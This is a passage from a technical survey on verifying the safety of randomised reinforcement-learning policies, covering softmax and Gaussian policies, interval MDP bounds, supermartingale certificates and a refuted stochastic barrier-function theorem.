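| Ordinary PPO | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On larger grids, SafeAdapt stayed safe in the first task but did slightly worse in the second.

The guarantee covers only the greedy policy. Anisimov and colleagues define a safe policy as one whose most likely action is safe in every safety-critical state, and they assume that the agent acts greedily. They explain that a sampler could draw an unsafe action even when the greedy action is safe. With a threshold of 0.75, the certificate would allow a sampled policy to take an unsafe action on almost a quarter of its visits to these states. Over ten visits, the chance of at least one unsafe action could reach about 94 percent. The trained networks may be much safer than that, but the proof does not show it. Raising the threshold would lower the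 risk without removing it, because a softmax layer always gives unsafe actions some probability.

An example from the same paper shows that the two versions of a policy can even move in opposite directions. Suppose that the first two of three actions are safe:

| Network | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an update | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | safe |
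| After the update | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | unsafe |

The update lowers the probability of the unsafe action from 0.40 to 0.39, which makes the sampled policy slightly safer, but the greedy policy now takes the unsafe action every time.

### Keeping unsafe actions out of the support

To be almost surely safe, a policy that samples must give unsafe actions a probability of exactly zero. *Guardian* (2025) writes this condition as supp π(· | s) ⊆ A_safe(s) for every state s, where supp π(· | s) is the set of actions with positive probability and A_safe(s) is the set of permitted actions. The condition guarantees safety only if permitted actions always lead to states that also have permitted actions, which the deletion test ensures.

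If the condition holds, the agent can choose among the permitted actions in any way. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), an agent switched between controller settings built in advance to keep the system within safe limits. It committed no violations in the tests, whether it chose greedily, took a random permitted setting 10 or 30 percent of the time, or always chose at random. But the average total reward fell from −1,873 for the greedy policy to −2,353 for the fully random one, and the average number of switches rose from 27 to 987.

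Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, try to build the restriction into learning. They want the agent to avoid unsafe states during training as well as afterwards. A behaviour policy π_b, which randomises only among safe actions, collects all the data. It need not be good at the task. From these data, the algorithm learns a value Q(s, a) for each action, with a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. When there are finitely many actions, the resulting policy is a softmax weighted by the behaviour policy:

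π(a | s) = π̃_b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ) ÷ Σ_c π̃_b(c | s) · exp(Q(s, c)/λ).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy π̃_b is a smoothed version of the behaviour policy π_b, given by (1 − η) · π_b(a | s) + η/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions and η is a small positive number. Lim and colleagues smooth the policy so that the penalty, which involves dividing by these probabilities, is always well defined. They note that this does not make training less safe, because the unsmoothed policy collects the data. But because of the smoothing, the final policy gives every action a positive probability. Without it, an action with zero probability under π_b would keep probability zero whatever its value, and the support would stay safe.

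Suppose one of four actions is unsafe and η is 0.01, so the smoothed policy takes the unsafe action with probability 0.0025. If the unsafe action has value 0 and each safe action has value 1, the final policy takes the unsafe action with probability 0.0009 for λ = 1 and about 1 in 9 million for λ = 0.1. With λ = 1, the chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 visits is about 60 percent. A designer could avoid this by setting η to zero and considering only actions that the behaviour policy can take.

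Lim and colleagues call the assumption that the behaviour policy stays within the safe states "primarily conceptual" and accept a small probability of unsafe visits in practice. In Frozen Lake, they can set the probability of stepping into a hole to zero by hand. In larger problems, they train a network to imitate a controller or a set of safe recordings. They warn that a network trained on recordings may give positive probability to behaviour that never occurs in them, so it does not strictly guarantee safety when it acts. They therefore use that network only to guide learning from the recordings, not to collect new data.

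In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode counted as unsafe if the pole ever leaned by more than 9 degrees. The paper's method had fewer unsafe episodes than the comparison methods at most levels of performance. This is evidence that the method lowers risk, but not that its policies give unsafe actions zero probability.

### What greedy deployment restores and what it gives up

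The obvious remedy is to sample during training and act greedily afterwards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common setting in deep reinforcement learning and in the later training of language models. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, the greedy policy takes only one action in each state, so almost-sure safety becomes possible again. Verification also becomes easier. In Crazy Climber, the greedy policy's Markov chain has a fifth as many states as the sampled policy's and took a ninth of the time to check.

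Acting greedily does not by itself make a network safe, however. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) tested several trained policies on 3,000 simulated missions in each mode. Violations were losses of crewed aircraft and entries into closed airspace. PPO-Lag is a version of PPO that penalises expected violations with an adjustable weight:

| Training method | Missions with violations, greedy | Missions with violations, sampled |
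|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 12 | 174 |
| PPO-Lag with closed airspace blocked | 203 | 237 |

The paper attributes some of the violations to exploration remaining in policies whose training had not converged. Turning off this exploration greatly reduced violations by the first policy but only slightly reduced those by the second. Blocking enforced the rule it covered, so the second policy never entered closed airspace, but it still lost aircraft. Ordinary PPO, trained without constraints, violated the rules in 44 percent of missions even when it acted greedily.

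The theorem that a single goal never requires randomisation guarantees that some deterministic policy does at least as well as the sampled one, but the greedy version of the same network may do worse. Performance can also suffer when the actions are continuous. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) studies controllers trained with random noise on their actions and used without it. In some MDPs, the resulting controller falls short of the best deterministic one by at least 0.28 · L · √d · σ, where σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of action components and L measures how steeply performance can change.

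For the combinations of goals in the earlier cases, the loss can be total:

| Goal | A randomised policy that meets it | Its greedy version |
|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, each with positive probability | Chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | Gives the second outcome probability zero |
| Expected cost of at most 0.3, with the highest possible reward | Takes the risky action with probability 0.3 and earns 4.4 | Always takes the safe action and earns 2 |
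| Punctual more than 90% of the time, under 27 minutes on average | After two failed trains, commits to trains with probability 0.6 and otherwise cycles | Always commits to trains and is punctual 87% of the time |
| Visits to A and B infinitely often, without memory | Chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | Never visits B |

A designer can recover all four without sampling from a softmax layer at every step. For the first three, the agent can pick one of two deterministic policies at random at the start. The patrol robot can alternate using one bit of memory. But the designer has to build in the random choice or the memory, because making an existing network take its most likely action doesn't add either one.

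## Bounding the failure probability of a softmax controller over a short horizon

Gross and Spieker's method lists every state an agent can reach, so it works only for finite models. Many controllers act on positions and speeds, which vary continuously. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) presents a method for computing an upper bound on the probability that a softmax policy in such a system fails within a fixed number of steps.

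In their model, the current state and the action determine the next state, and all the randomness comes from the policy. For a single starting state, a program could find the exact failure probability by following every sequence of actions. Seven steps with two possible actions at each give only 128 sequences. But the guarantee usually has to cover a range of starting states, such as every height between 5 and 9 metres. Bacci (2021), whose doctoral thesis *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes the method in more detail, notes that enumeration fails because such a range contains infinitely many states. The network may give different action probabilities in each.

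### From scores to intervals

The method groups states into regions. With two variables, such as height and speed, each region is a polygon whose sides are limited to certain directions. Rectangles have horizontal and vertical sides, and octagons add diagonal ones. A designer can also choose custom slopes that follow the boundaries where the network's most probable action changes. With more variables, the regions are polyhedra.

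For each region, the program needs the range of probabilities that the network gives to each action. It starts with the scores. The hidden layers consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum y of its inputs plus a constant and outputs z = max(0, y). A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can represent such a unit exactly. It uses a switch d, which is either 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

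0 ≤ z − y ≤ M · d and 0 ≤ z ≤ M · (1 − d).

If d = 0, z equals y and y cannot be negative. If d = 1, z is zero and y cannot be positive. Given these constraints for every unit and linear inequalities that describe the region, a standard solver can find the highest and lowest scores an action receives in the region.

Softmax is not linear, so the program applies it afterwards. An action is most probable when its own score is as high as possible and all other scores are as low as possible. If the score of each action b lies between ℓ_b and u_b, the probability of action a is at most

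exp(uₐ) ÷ (exp(uₐ) + Σ exp(ℓ_b)), summed over all actions b other than a.

Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives the lowest probability. The paper's formula has 1 − ℓ_b instead of ℓ_b, which looks like a misprint because the formula as printed would not always give a valid upper bound.

Suppose a car's controller scores "brake" between 1 and 2 and "accelerate" between 0 and 1.5 throughout a region. The probability of braking then lies between 1/(1 + e⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.38 and 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88. The true range may be narrower, because the highest score for braking and the lowest for accelerating may occur in different states.

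Such a wide interval gives little information about what the car will do, so Bacci and Parker set a limit φ on the width of the intervals, and their program splits each region until all of its intervals are narrower than φ. To save time, the program first samples 1,000 states from the region. If their action probabilities differ by more than φ, it splits the region at once. Otherwise it runs the exact calculation, because the sample may have missed an extreme. The program chooses the cut that best separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

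### The worst case over all intervals

The regions and intervals form an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. It doesn't specify which part of the region the agent is in or which probabilities within the intervals apply at each step, so the program computes the failure probability for the worst combination of both.

Bacci and Parker prove that this worst case is a sound upper bound. For every state s, every region ŝ that contains s and every number of steps k,

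P(failure within k steps from s) ≤ Pᵐᵃˣ(failure within k steps from ŝ).

The left side of the inequality is the true failure probability under the softmax policy, and the right side is the worst-case probability in the interval MDP. The proof is by induction on k. The inequality holds for k = 0 because a region counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. For larger k, the worst case is taken over a set of combinations that includes the true one, which pairs the part of the region containing s with the policy's actual probabilities at s. Each action then leads to a region that contains the true next state, where the inequality already holds for k − 1 steps. The printed proof instead sets every transition probability to the upper end of its interval. These values generally add up to more than one, but using the actual probabilities fixes the proof.

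The bound can be far above the true probability. Suppose the car crashes only if it accelerates twice in a row, and the probability of accelerating is between 0.12 and 0.62 in the first region and between 0.05 and 0.30 in the second. The bound is 0.62 · 0.30 ≈ 0.19, but the true probability could be as low as 0.12 · 0.05 = 0.006. More steps can widen the gap. Bacci writes that the range for a path of k steps is smaller than φᵏ, but this is not true in general. If every step on a path has a probability between 0.9 and 1, the probability of a seven-step path can be anywhere between 0.48 and 1.

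### Three controllers

Bacci and Parker used PPO to train controllers for three simulated systems:

- A paddle can hit a bouncing ball downward to add speed. The controller fails if the ball stops bouncing.
- A car follows another that travels at a constant 28 metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and it fails if it runs into the car in front.
- A controller balances an inverted pendulum by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. It fails if the pendulum leaves the range from which it can still return upright.

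Each network had two hidden layers. The ranges in the table come from different settings of the method:

| System | Units per hidden layer | Steps | Upper bound on failure probability | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small starting region | 32 | 20 | 0.0 | 1–2 |
| Ball, large starting region | 32 | 20 | 0.0–0.63 | 30–111 |
| Cruise control | 64 | 7 | 0.031–0.62 | 29–176 |
| Inverted pendulum | 64 | 6 | 0.057 | 69–71 |

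The numbers of steps are typically the largest that the program could handle within three hours on a four-core computer. For the pendulum, seven steps took too long with rectangles, and even six took too long with octagons. The program spent most of its time building the interval MDP rather than solving it.

The cruise-control results show how strongly the bound depends on the settings:

| Shape of regions | Width limit φ | Bound with merging | Bound without merging |
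|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.33 | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.040 (176 min) |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.031 (152 min) |
| Custom slopes | 0.33 | 0.47 (70 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 0.62 (29 min) | 0.17 (64 min) |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 0.12 (30 min) | 0.12 (52 min) |
| Custom slopes | 0.5 | 0.53 (34 min) | 0.16 (48 min) |

When merging, the program absorbs a new region into an earlier one that fully contains it. This cuts the running time by about 30 to 60 percent here, but it can raise the bound sharply. Bacci's explanation is that a large region may absorb many small ones, and if it also overlaps the unsafe states, all the regions that lead to it inherit a high failure probability. The program does not split such a region as long as the network behaves similarly throughout it, because the splitting rule depends only on action probabilities. Bacci suggests also splitting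 regions whose failure bounds are loose.

An engineer who tolerates a 5 percent risk over seven steps could accept the cruise controller based on any one of the three bounds below 0.05. The other nine bounds came from settings too coarse to decide whether the risk is below 5 percent, so they would not show that the controller is too dangerous.

### Zero and almost zero

The result of 0.0 for the ball needs checking because here, as in the finite games, a softmax policy can have a failure probability of exactly zero only if every policy is safe. That would mean no sequence of actions can make the ball stop within 20 steps from any of the starting states.

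The figure in the paper's table could be rounded, but Bacci and Parker write in the text that the ball is "fully safe (maximum probability 0)". This is plausible because the 20 steps cover only two seconds, given the thesis's time step of 0.1 seconds for the ball. A ball that starts 5 to 9 metres up takes roughly 0.9 to 1.5 seconds to reach the ground, and without a hit from the paddle it bounces only once in two seconds. A search for any path from the starting regions to an unsafe one would settle whether the probability is exactly 0.

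For the same large starting region, rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 with merging and 0.006 without. If the zero is exact, both figures are due entirely to the approximation, so a positive bound can be very misleading.

A positive bound therefore neither proves nor refutes almost-sure safety. The interval MDP also gives no lower bound on the risk, because its regions may include states that the controller never reaches, and a single unsafe state makes a whole region count as unsafe. A path to failure in the interval MDP may therefore not exist in the real system, even if every interval along it lies above zero.

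In other interval MDPs, an interval can leave open whether a transition is possible at all, as an interval from 0 to 0.1 does. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an approximation that can make the set of reachable states too large and so add transitions whose intervals start at zero. The paper also shows that a different construction, based on sampled runs, can avoid such intervals given enough samples, so that each transition has either probability exactly zero or an interval that excludes zero. But its guarantee is probabilistic, so it does not establish the zeros with certainty.

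It is often easier to show that a softmax policy is not almost surely safe than to bound its risk, because a single sequence of actions that ends in failure is enough. For cruise control, a hand calculation shows that every policy fails from at least one starting state. The starting region in the paper allows a gap of 3 metres and a speed of 32 metres per second, which is 4 more than that of the car in front. At the stated braking rate, the car needs a gap of 4²/2 = 8 metres to slow to the other's speed without a collision. With the thesis's time step of 0.1 seconds, the cars collide by step 9 even under constant braking. On these figures, the probability of failure from this state is at most 0.031 over seven steps and exactly 1 over nine.

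Randomisation is one reason the method stops after a fixed number of steps. For deterministic policies, Bacci could look for an invariant, a set of states that the controller never leaves. In the thesis, Bacci used this approach to prove all 11 deterministic controllers for the ball safe for unlimited time, in less than a minute each on average. Bacci considers an invariant highly unlikely for a randomised policy, because every action always has some chance of being chosen.

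### How far current tools reach

Most verification tools do not check a policy's behaviour over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies tools by whether they check single decisions or whole runs. Only three entries in its main table cover several steps, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. The survey does not discuss Bacci and Parker's method.

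In a typical single-decision check, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the tool tries to prove that "left" or "right" scores higher than "forward" for every sensor reading within a given margin of error. Like SafeAdapt's certificate, this covers only the greedy policy. Marzari and colleagues warn that even a policy that passes such a check at every step can fail over a long run as small errors accumulate.

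Checking single decisions can already be slow. In a comparison the survey reports for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision, while an approximate method mapped 90.5 percent of them in 0.3 seconds. For whole runs, there are no standard benchmarks, and Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck. The open problems they list include rare failures over long periods and networks that use softmax and attention internally, as language models do. Many verification tools rely on piecewise linear functions, and neither softmax nor attention is piecewise linear. Bacci and Parker could work around this because their networks use softmax only in the last step.

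Newer software simplifies parts of their method. They had to extend the model checker PRISM to solve interval MDPs, but Storm supports interval MDPs, as the tutorial by Volk and colleagues shows. This saves programming work but little running time, since building the interval MDP takes longer than solving it.

Network size is a further obstacle. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), methods that compute all the states a neural controller can reach work only for networks with hundreds of neurons. Bacci and Parker's networks, with 64 or 128 hidden units in total, are small enough. Generative planners, which draw a planned path at random, have millions of neurons, and the paper describes verifying them directly as intractable. It instead uses the large network to generate a path and a small controller to follow it, so the proof only has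 to show that the small controller stays close to the path.

Statistical methods avoid the problem of network size because they only require observations of the policy in action. The SPoRt method of Cloete and colleagues handles randomised policies with continuous states and actions, and it needs no model of the environment. Its guarantee for the base policy holds with 99.99999 percent confidence, which is not a proof. Long runs are a problem here too, so Cloete and colleagues kept the number of steps low by having the controller act only a tenth as often as usual. Even then, a new policy with a guaranteed violation probability of at most 10 percent reached its goal only 2.1 percent faster than the base policy.

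## Certificates for controllers with continuous states and noise

Bacci and Parker's bounds cover only a fixed number of steps. A supermartingale certificate can cover unlimited time and works for systems with infinitely many states. It is a function V that gives every state a non-negative number, such that the expected value of V after one step is never higher than its current value. A verifier only has to check single steps, because probability theory extends the result to whole runs.

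For a randomised policy π, the condition at a state s is

Σₐ π(a | s) · E[V(s′) | s, a] ≤ V(s),

where s′ is the next state. If the actions are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The average covers the policy's random choices as well as the environment's, so it makes no difference to the mathematics which of them supplies the randomness.

Suppose an agent starts at 5 on the number line. At each step, it moves down by one with probability 0.6 or up by one with probability 0.4, and it stops when it reaches 0. The environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Will the agent reach 0, and how likely is it to reach 20 first?

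### Proving that the agent arrives

For the first question, let V(x) = x. The expected next position is 0.6(x − 1) + 0.4(x + 1) = x − 0.2, so V falls by 0.2 per step on average. If a non-negative function falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step on average everywhere outside a target, then the agent almost surely reaches the target.

To see why, let T be the number of steps until the agent arrives. Up to then, V loses at least ε per step on average, but it cannot drop below zero. For every n, therefore,

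0 ≤ E[V after min(T, n) steps] ≤ V(s₀) − ε · E[min(T, n)],

where s₀ is the starting state. It follows that E[min(T, n)] is at most V(s₀)/ε for every n, and so E[T] is too, which makes T almost surely finite. For the agent on the line, the bound is 5/0.2 = 25 steps. This is also the exact average, because V falls by exactly 0.2 per step and ends at exactly 0.

The rule is sufficient but not necessary. With a fair coin, the agent still reaches 0 almost surely, but it needs infinitely many steps on average, so no function with a fixed expected decrease exists.

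Policies with full support can pass this test. Suppose one action lowers V by ε on average and every other action raises it by at most M. A policy that takes the first action with probability 1 − η lowers V by at least (1 − η)ε − ηM on average, which is positive when η is below ε/(ε + M). On the number line, ε and M are both 1, so the agent may step the wrong way with any probability below 1/2.

### Bounding the risk

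For the second question, suppose that V is at least λ in every unsafe state. Imagine freezing each run at the moment when V first reaches λ. The expected value of V still never rises, so after n steps it is at most V(s₀). The frozen runs each contribute at least λ to this average, and the others contribute at least zero. The probability that V has reached λ by step n is therefore at most V(s₀)/λ. Since this holds for every n,

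P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(s₀)/λ.

This result is called Ville's inequality. How good the bound is depends on the function:

| Function | Bound on reaching 20 before 0, starting from 5 |
|---|---|
| x | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| (3/2)ˣ | (2/3)¹⁵ ≈ 0.0023 |
| (3/2)ˣ − 1 | ≈ 0.0020 |

The expected value of (3/2)ˣ stays constant, because 0.6 · (2/3) + 0.4 · (3/2) = 1. The expected value of the third function also stays constant, but the function is zero at 0, so runs that end there no longer add to the bound, and the bound equals the exact probability.

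*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) combines the two guarantees for a random walk that drifts away from its target, 0. The walk starts at 10, moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and stops at 0. One function shows that the walk reaches 50 before 0 with probability at most 0.38. A second function, 50 − x, falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the walk cannot stay between 0 and 50 forever. It therefore reaches 0 with probability at least 0.62. The true probability is about 0.67, and replacing 50 with larger numbers brings the bound as close to it as desired.

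### What a bound of zero requires

For any finite λ, the bound V(s₀)/λ is zero only if V(s₀) = 0. The expected value of V after the next step is then also zero. Since V is never negative, it is almost surely zero after that step and, by the same argument, after every later one. The states where V is zero therefore form a set that contains no unsafe state and that the process almost surely never leaves. Conversely, for any such set, the function that is 0 inside the set and 1 outside it is a certificate.

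Proving almost-sure safety this way therefore means finding a set that the process leaves with probability zero. The deletion test computes such a set for finite MDPs. For the agent on the line, no such set contains 5 but not 20, because the agent could step up fifteen times in a row, with a probability of about one in a million. To make 20 unreachable, the policy would have to always step down at some state along the way, such as 19.

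The method in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) has the same limit. To prove safety with probability p, it requires V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, but 1/(1 − p) is undefined when p = 1. In that case, Mallik and Žikelić recommend proving sure safety instead, using a classical barrier function that ignores probabilities.

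### Training a network as a certificate

Finding a suitable function by hand is rarely possible when a neural network controls a robot in continuous space. Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee therefore proposed training a second network to serve as the certificate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, build on that method. The second network has to satisfy four conditions:

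- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, for some λ > 1.
- Wherever V is at most λ and the system is outside the target, V falls by at least ε on average.

The first guarantee implies that a run almost surely reaches either the target or the level λ. The second implies that it reaches λ before the target with probability at most 1/λ. The system therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

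*Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises how such networks are trained. The program adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a finite sample of states. A checker then searches the whole state space for violations. If it finds any, the program adds them to the sample and trains the network again.

The checker can cover a continuous space by testing only the points of a grid, because it uses a bound on how quickly the functions involved can change. Suppose the expected decrease in V changes by at most 20 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.001 of a grid point. If V falls by at least 0.03 in expectation at every grid point, it falls by at least 0.03 − 20 · 0.001 = 0.01 in expectation everywhere. A successful check proves this regardless of how the network was trained. However, the grid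 needs about nine million points for a square with sides of length 3, and each further dimension multiplies that number by thousands.

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a robot that has to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbs every step. They first trained the controller with PPO, then trained the controller and certificate together. The method found no certificate for the whole route, and the PPO controller occasionally hit a wall. They then split the task into shorter trips between rooms, with a limit of four hours for each. The guaranteed probabilities for the successful trips included 75.1, 71.4 and 57.7 percent.

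When two trips are joined, their guarantees multiply, so trips with guarantees of 75.1 and 71.4 percent have a combined guarantee of only 53.6 percent. That is slightly less than the 57.7 percent proved for a single controller covering the same route. These are lower bounds, and the real controllers may do much better. None of the plotted runs for the final three-part route touches a wall.

The paper also proves a tighter bound. If V shrinks on average by a factor γ < 1 at each step, and takes at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ instead of 1/λ. With values typical of the nine rooms and λ = 100, the guarantee rises from 99 to 99.87 percent. It never reaches 100 percent, because γᴺ/λ is always positive.

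Polynomial certificates sometimes work better than neural ones. On a model of predators and prey, Cao and colleagues used polynom
certificates to prove that the system safely reaches its target with probability at least 0.9, whereas ten rounds of training small networks produced no valid certificate.

### Goals that must recur

More recent certificates cover all omega-regular specifications, which are those a finite automaton can check. One standard way to express them is with Streett pairs. Each pair (A, B) of sets of states requires any run that visits A infinitely often to also visit B infinitely often.

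*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a certificate for almost-sure satisfaction that has two parts. The first is a set of states that the system almost surely never leaves, which ensures safety. The second is a non-negative function that falls by at least ε on average in states in A but not in B, does not rise on average in states in neither, and may rise in states in B.

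The patrol robot that tosses a fair coin at its hub has a simple certificate of this kind. To show that it visits B infinitely often, let A in the Streett pair be the set of all states. The expected number of steps to B then works as the function:

| State | Expected steps to B | 10 minus the discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 3 | 7.63 |
| A | 4 | 7.87 |
| B | 0 | 6.87 |

From the hub, the number falls from 3 to an expected (4 + 0)/2 = 2. From A it falls from 4 to 3. From B it rises from 0 to 3, which is allowed. The same argument with A and B swapped covers visits to A. The robot that goes to B with probability 1/(n + 1) on visit n has no such certificate because its expected wait is infinite, although it also returns almost surely.

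The last column illustrates the main result of the 2026 paper. Reinforcement learning programs commonly estimate a value function, which gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under a policy. If the robot receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at B and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is at most 10. Subtracting the value from 10 gives a function that falls by 0.26 on average at the hub and by 0.24 at A. Abate and colleagues prove that this construction works for any policy that almost surely meets such a goal, provided the expected time to reach B has a uniform upper bound. For general Streett pairs, they adapt the reward.

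The experiments used a slippery 20-by-20 grid and eight specifications, each with one policy that almost surely met it and one that did not. The certificates passed the check for all eight good policies and failed it for all eight bad ones. However, the program computed the value functions exactly from a known model. For larger systems it would have to learn them approximately, and according to the paper, no method yet learns omega-regular certificates from data.

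Two papers from 2025 extended certificates to specifications that hold with probability below one. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses one function to bound the probability of leaving a region and another to show that a run that stays there will almost surely keep returning to its goal. The first function starts at −d or below, is at least 0 in the states to avoid, and falls by at least ε per step on average. If all its changes lie within an interval of width M, the probability of leaving the region is at most exp(−8εd/M²).

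If the agent on the line keeps walking below 0, the function x − 20 gives d = 15, ε = 0.2 and M = 2. The bound is e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, almost as good as the bound from (3/2)ˣ, and a linear function is much easier to find. But an exponential is never zero, so this bound cannot prove safety with probability one.

The 2025 paper by Abate and colleagues shows that the same division works for every specification that does not depend on how a run begins. A suitable region always exists, giving the exact probability in finite systems and a value as close to it as desired in others.

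These works differ in whether the policy itself may randomise:

| Work | What it certifies | Who may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | Reaching a target safely, with probability below one | Only the environment |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Omega-regular specifications, with probability below one | Only the environment |
| Abate and colleagues, 2025 | Bounds on the probability of omega-regular specifications | Both in theory, since it covers any Markov chain; the algorithm builds policies from polynomials |
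| Abate and colleagues, 2026 | Omega-regular specifications, almost surely | Both in theory; the experiments use deterministic policies |
| Mallik and Žikelić | Safety and reachability when some of the system's parameters are unknown | Only the environment |

The restriction in the last row is partly a matter of definition. Mallik and Žikelić also have certificates that cover every policy, and their algorithm finds them by requiring that V does not rise on average under any action. The same then holds for every random mixture of actions, so those certificates apply to randomised policies too.

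### Gaussian policies

Agents with continuous actions often use a Gaussian policy. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the agent draws its action from the corresponding normal distribution. This distribution has no upper or lower limit, so every range of actions, however extreme, has positive probability. If a large enough action can push the system out of a bounded safe region, the policy is not almost surely safe.

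Suppose a robot in a corridor chooses its next position with a Gaussian policy. The walls are 1 metre either side of the centre, and the standard deviation is 20 centimetres. The robot is safest if it aims for the centre at every step. It then hits a wall only if the draw is more than five standard deviations from the mean, which happens about once in 1.7 million draws. Over a million steps, the risk of hitting a wall is about 44 percent. The risk at each step is at least this high wherever the robot aims, so it almost surely hits a wall eventually.

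Cao and colleagues make the same point about Gaussian noise from the environment. If such noise is added to the state at every step, the system almost surely leaves any bounded safe set eventually. A certificate that first bounds the probability of ever leaving the set is then useless, even if the system is very likely to reach its target before it leaves. Cao and colleagues describe other conditions that only require the system to stay safe until it reaches the target.

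Unbounded noise also undermines the neural certificates of Žikelić and colleagues, which assume that the system never leaves the bounded domain where V is defined. If noise can push the system out of this domain, the expected value of V is undefined. Cao and colleagues suggest extending V beyond the domain and requiring it to be at least λ there.

With bounded noise, almost-sure safety is possible. One of the examples in the comparison by Cao and colleagues follows the equations

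x′ = 0.6x + 0.05y + 0.01θ₁ and y′ = 0.6y + 0.005θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are random numbers between −1 and 1. The safe set contains the states where x and y both lie between −0.6 and 0.6. From any of these states, the next x is at most 0.40 from zero and the next y at most 0.365, so the system never leaves the safe set.

If Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation replaced θ₁ and θ₂, the system would almost surely leave. But leaving would require a draw more than 50 standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ per step. The running program might never produce such a draw. For example, the Box–Muller method, a common way to generate normal random numbers, cannot return a value more than about 8.6 standard deviations from the mean if it starts from 53-bit random numbers.

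Limiting the actions does not necessarily make a Gaussian policy safe. If a motor limits commands to a fixed range, every command within that range remains possible. Like a softmax policy, the policy is then almost surely safe only if almost every available command is safe.

### A theorem that Brownian motion refutes

Control engineers often keep a system safe with a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. Without noise, the system stays safe if the controller never lets h fall at a rate greater than its current value. Then h(t) is at least h(0) · e⁻ᵗ, so h stays positive if it starts positive.

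*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021) extended this idea to continuous-time systems with random noise. It defines a stochastic zero control barrier function by applying the same condition to averages, so that the expected rate of change of h must be at least −h. One of its theorems states that the system then stays safe forever with probability one.

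The theorem is false. So, Clark and Fan (2023), in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, refute it with Brownian motion, a continuous random movement whose displacement after time t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t. Clark is one of the authors of the correction. Let the safe region be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h, so the condition holds throughout the region. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 has left the region by time t with the probability that a standard normal number is more than 1/√t from zero:

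| Time | Probability of having left the safe region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% |

The probability tends to one, although the theorem implies it should be zero. The condition fails because it controls only an average. If each run stops when it reaches 0, the average position stays at 1 forever. By time 10,000, fewer than 1 percent of the runs are still safe, but their average position is about 125. Ville's inequality limits how high a non-negative quantity can climb, but here a run becomes unsafe by falling to 0.

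Clark's proof used induction on the successive times at which h crosses a certain level. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often in an arbitrarily short time after first touching it, so all the crossing times coincide and the induction cannot advance beyond the first. So and colleagues list five papers published between 2021 and 2023 that relied on the false guarantee.

### The price of a condition that works

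Clark's paper also contains a second kind of barrier function, the reciprocal kind, which grows to infinity at the boundary. So and colleagues could not confirm the original proof for it, but they found a new one that shows that these functions do guarantee safety with probability one. For the reciprocal function 1/h, the condition becomes

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² · α(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ is the strength of the noise in h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

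To see why this works, consider the case where σ = 1 and the controller pushes away from the boundary with μ = 1/h. The expected rate of change of 1/h is then zero. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts at h = 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching h = 0.01, and at most a 0.01 percent chance of ever reaching h = 0.0001. The system would have to pass every such level to reach the boundary, so the probability that it does is zero. The bound is zero even though 1/h starts at 1, because 1/h is infinite at the boundary.

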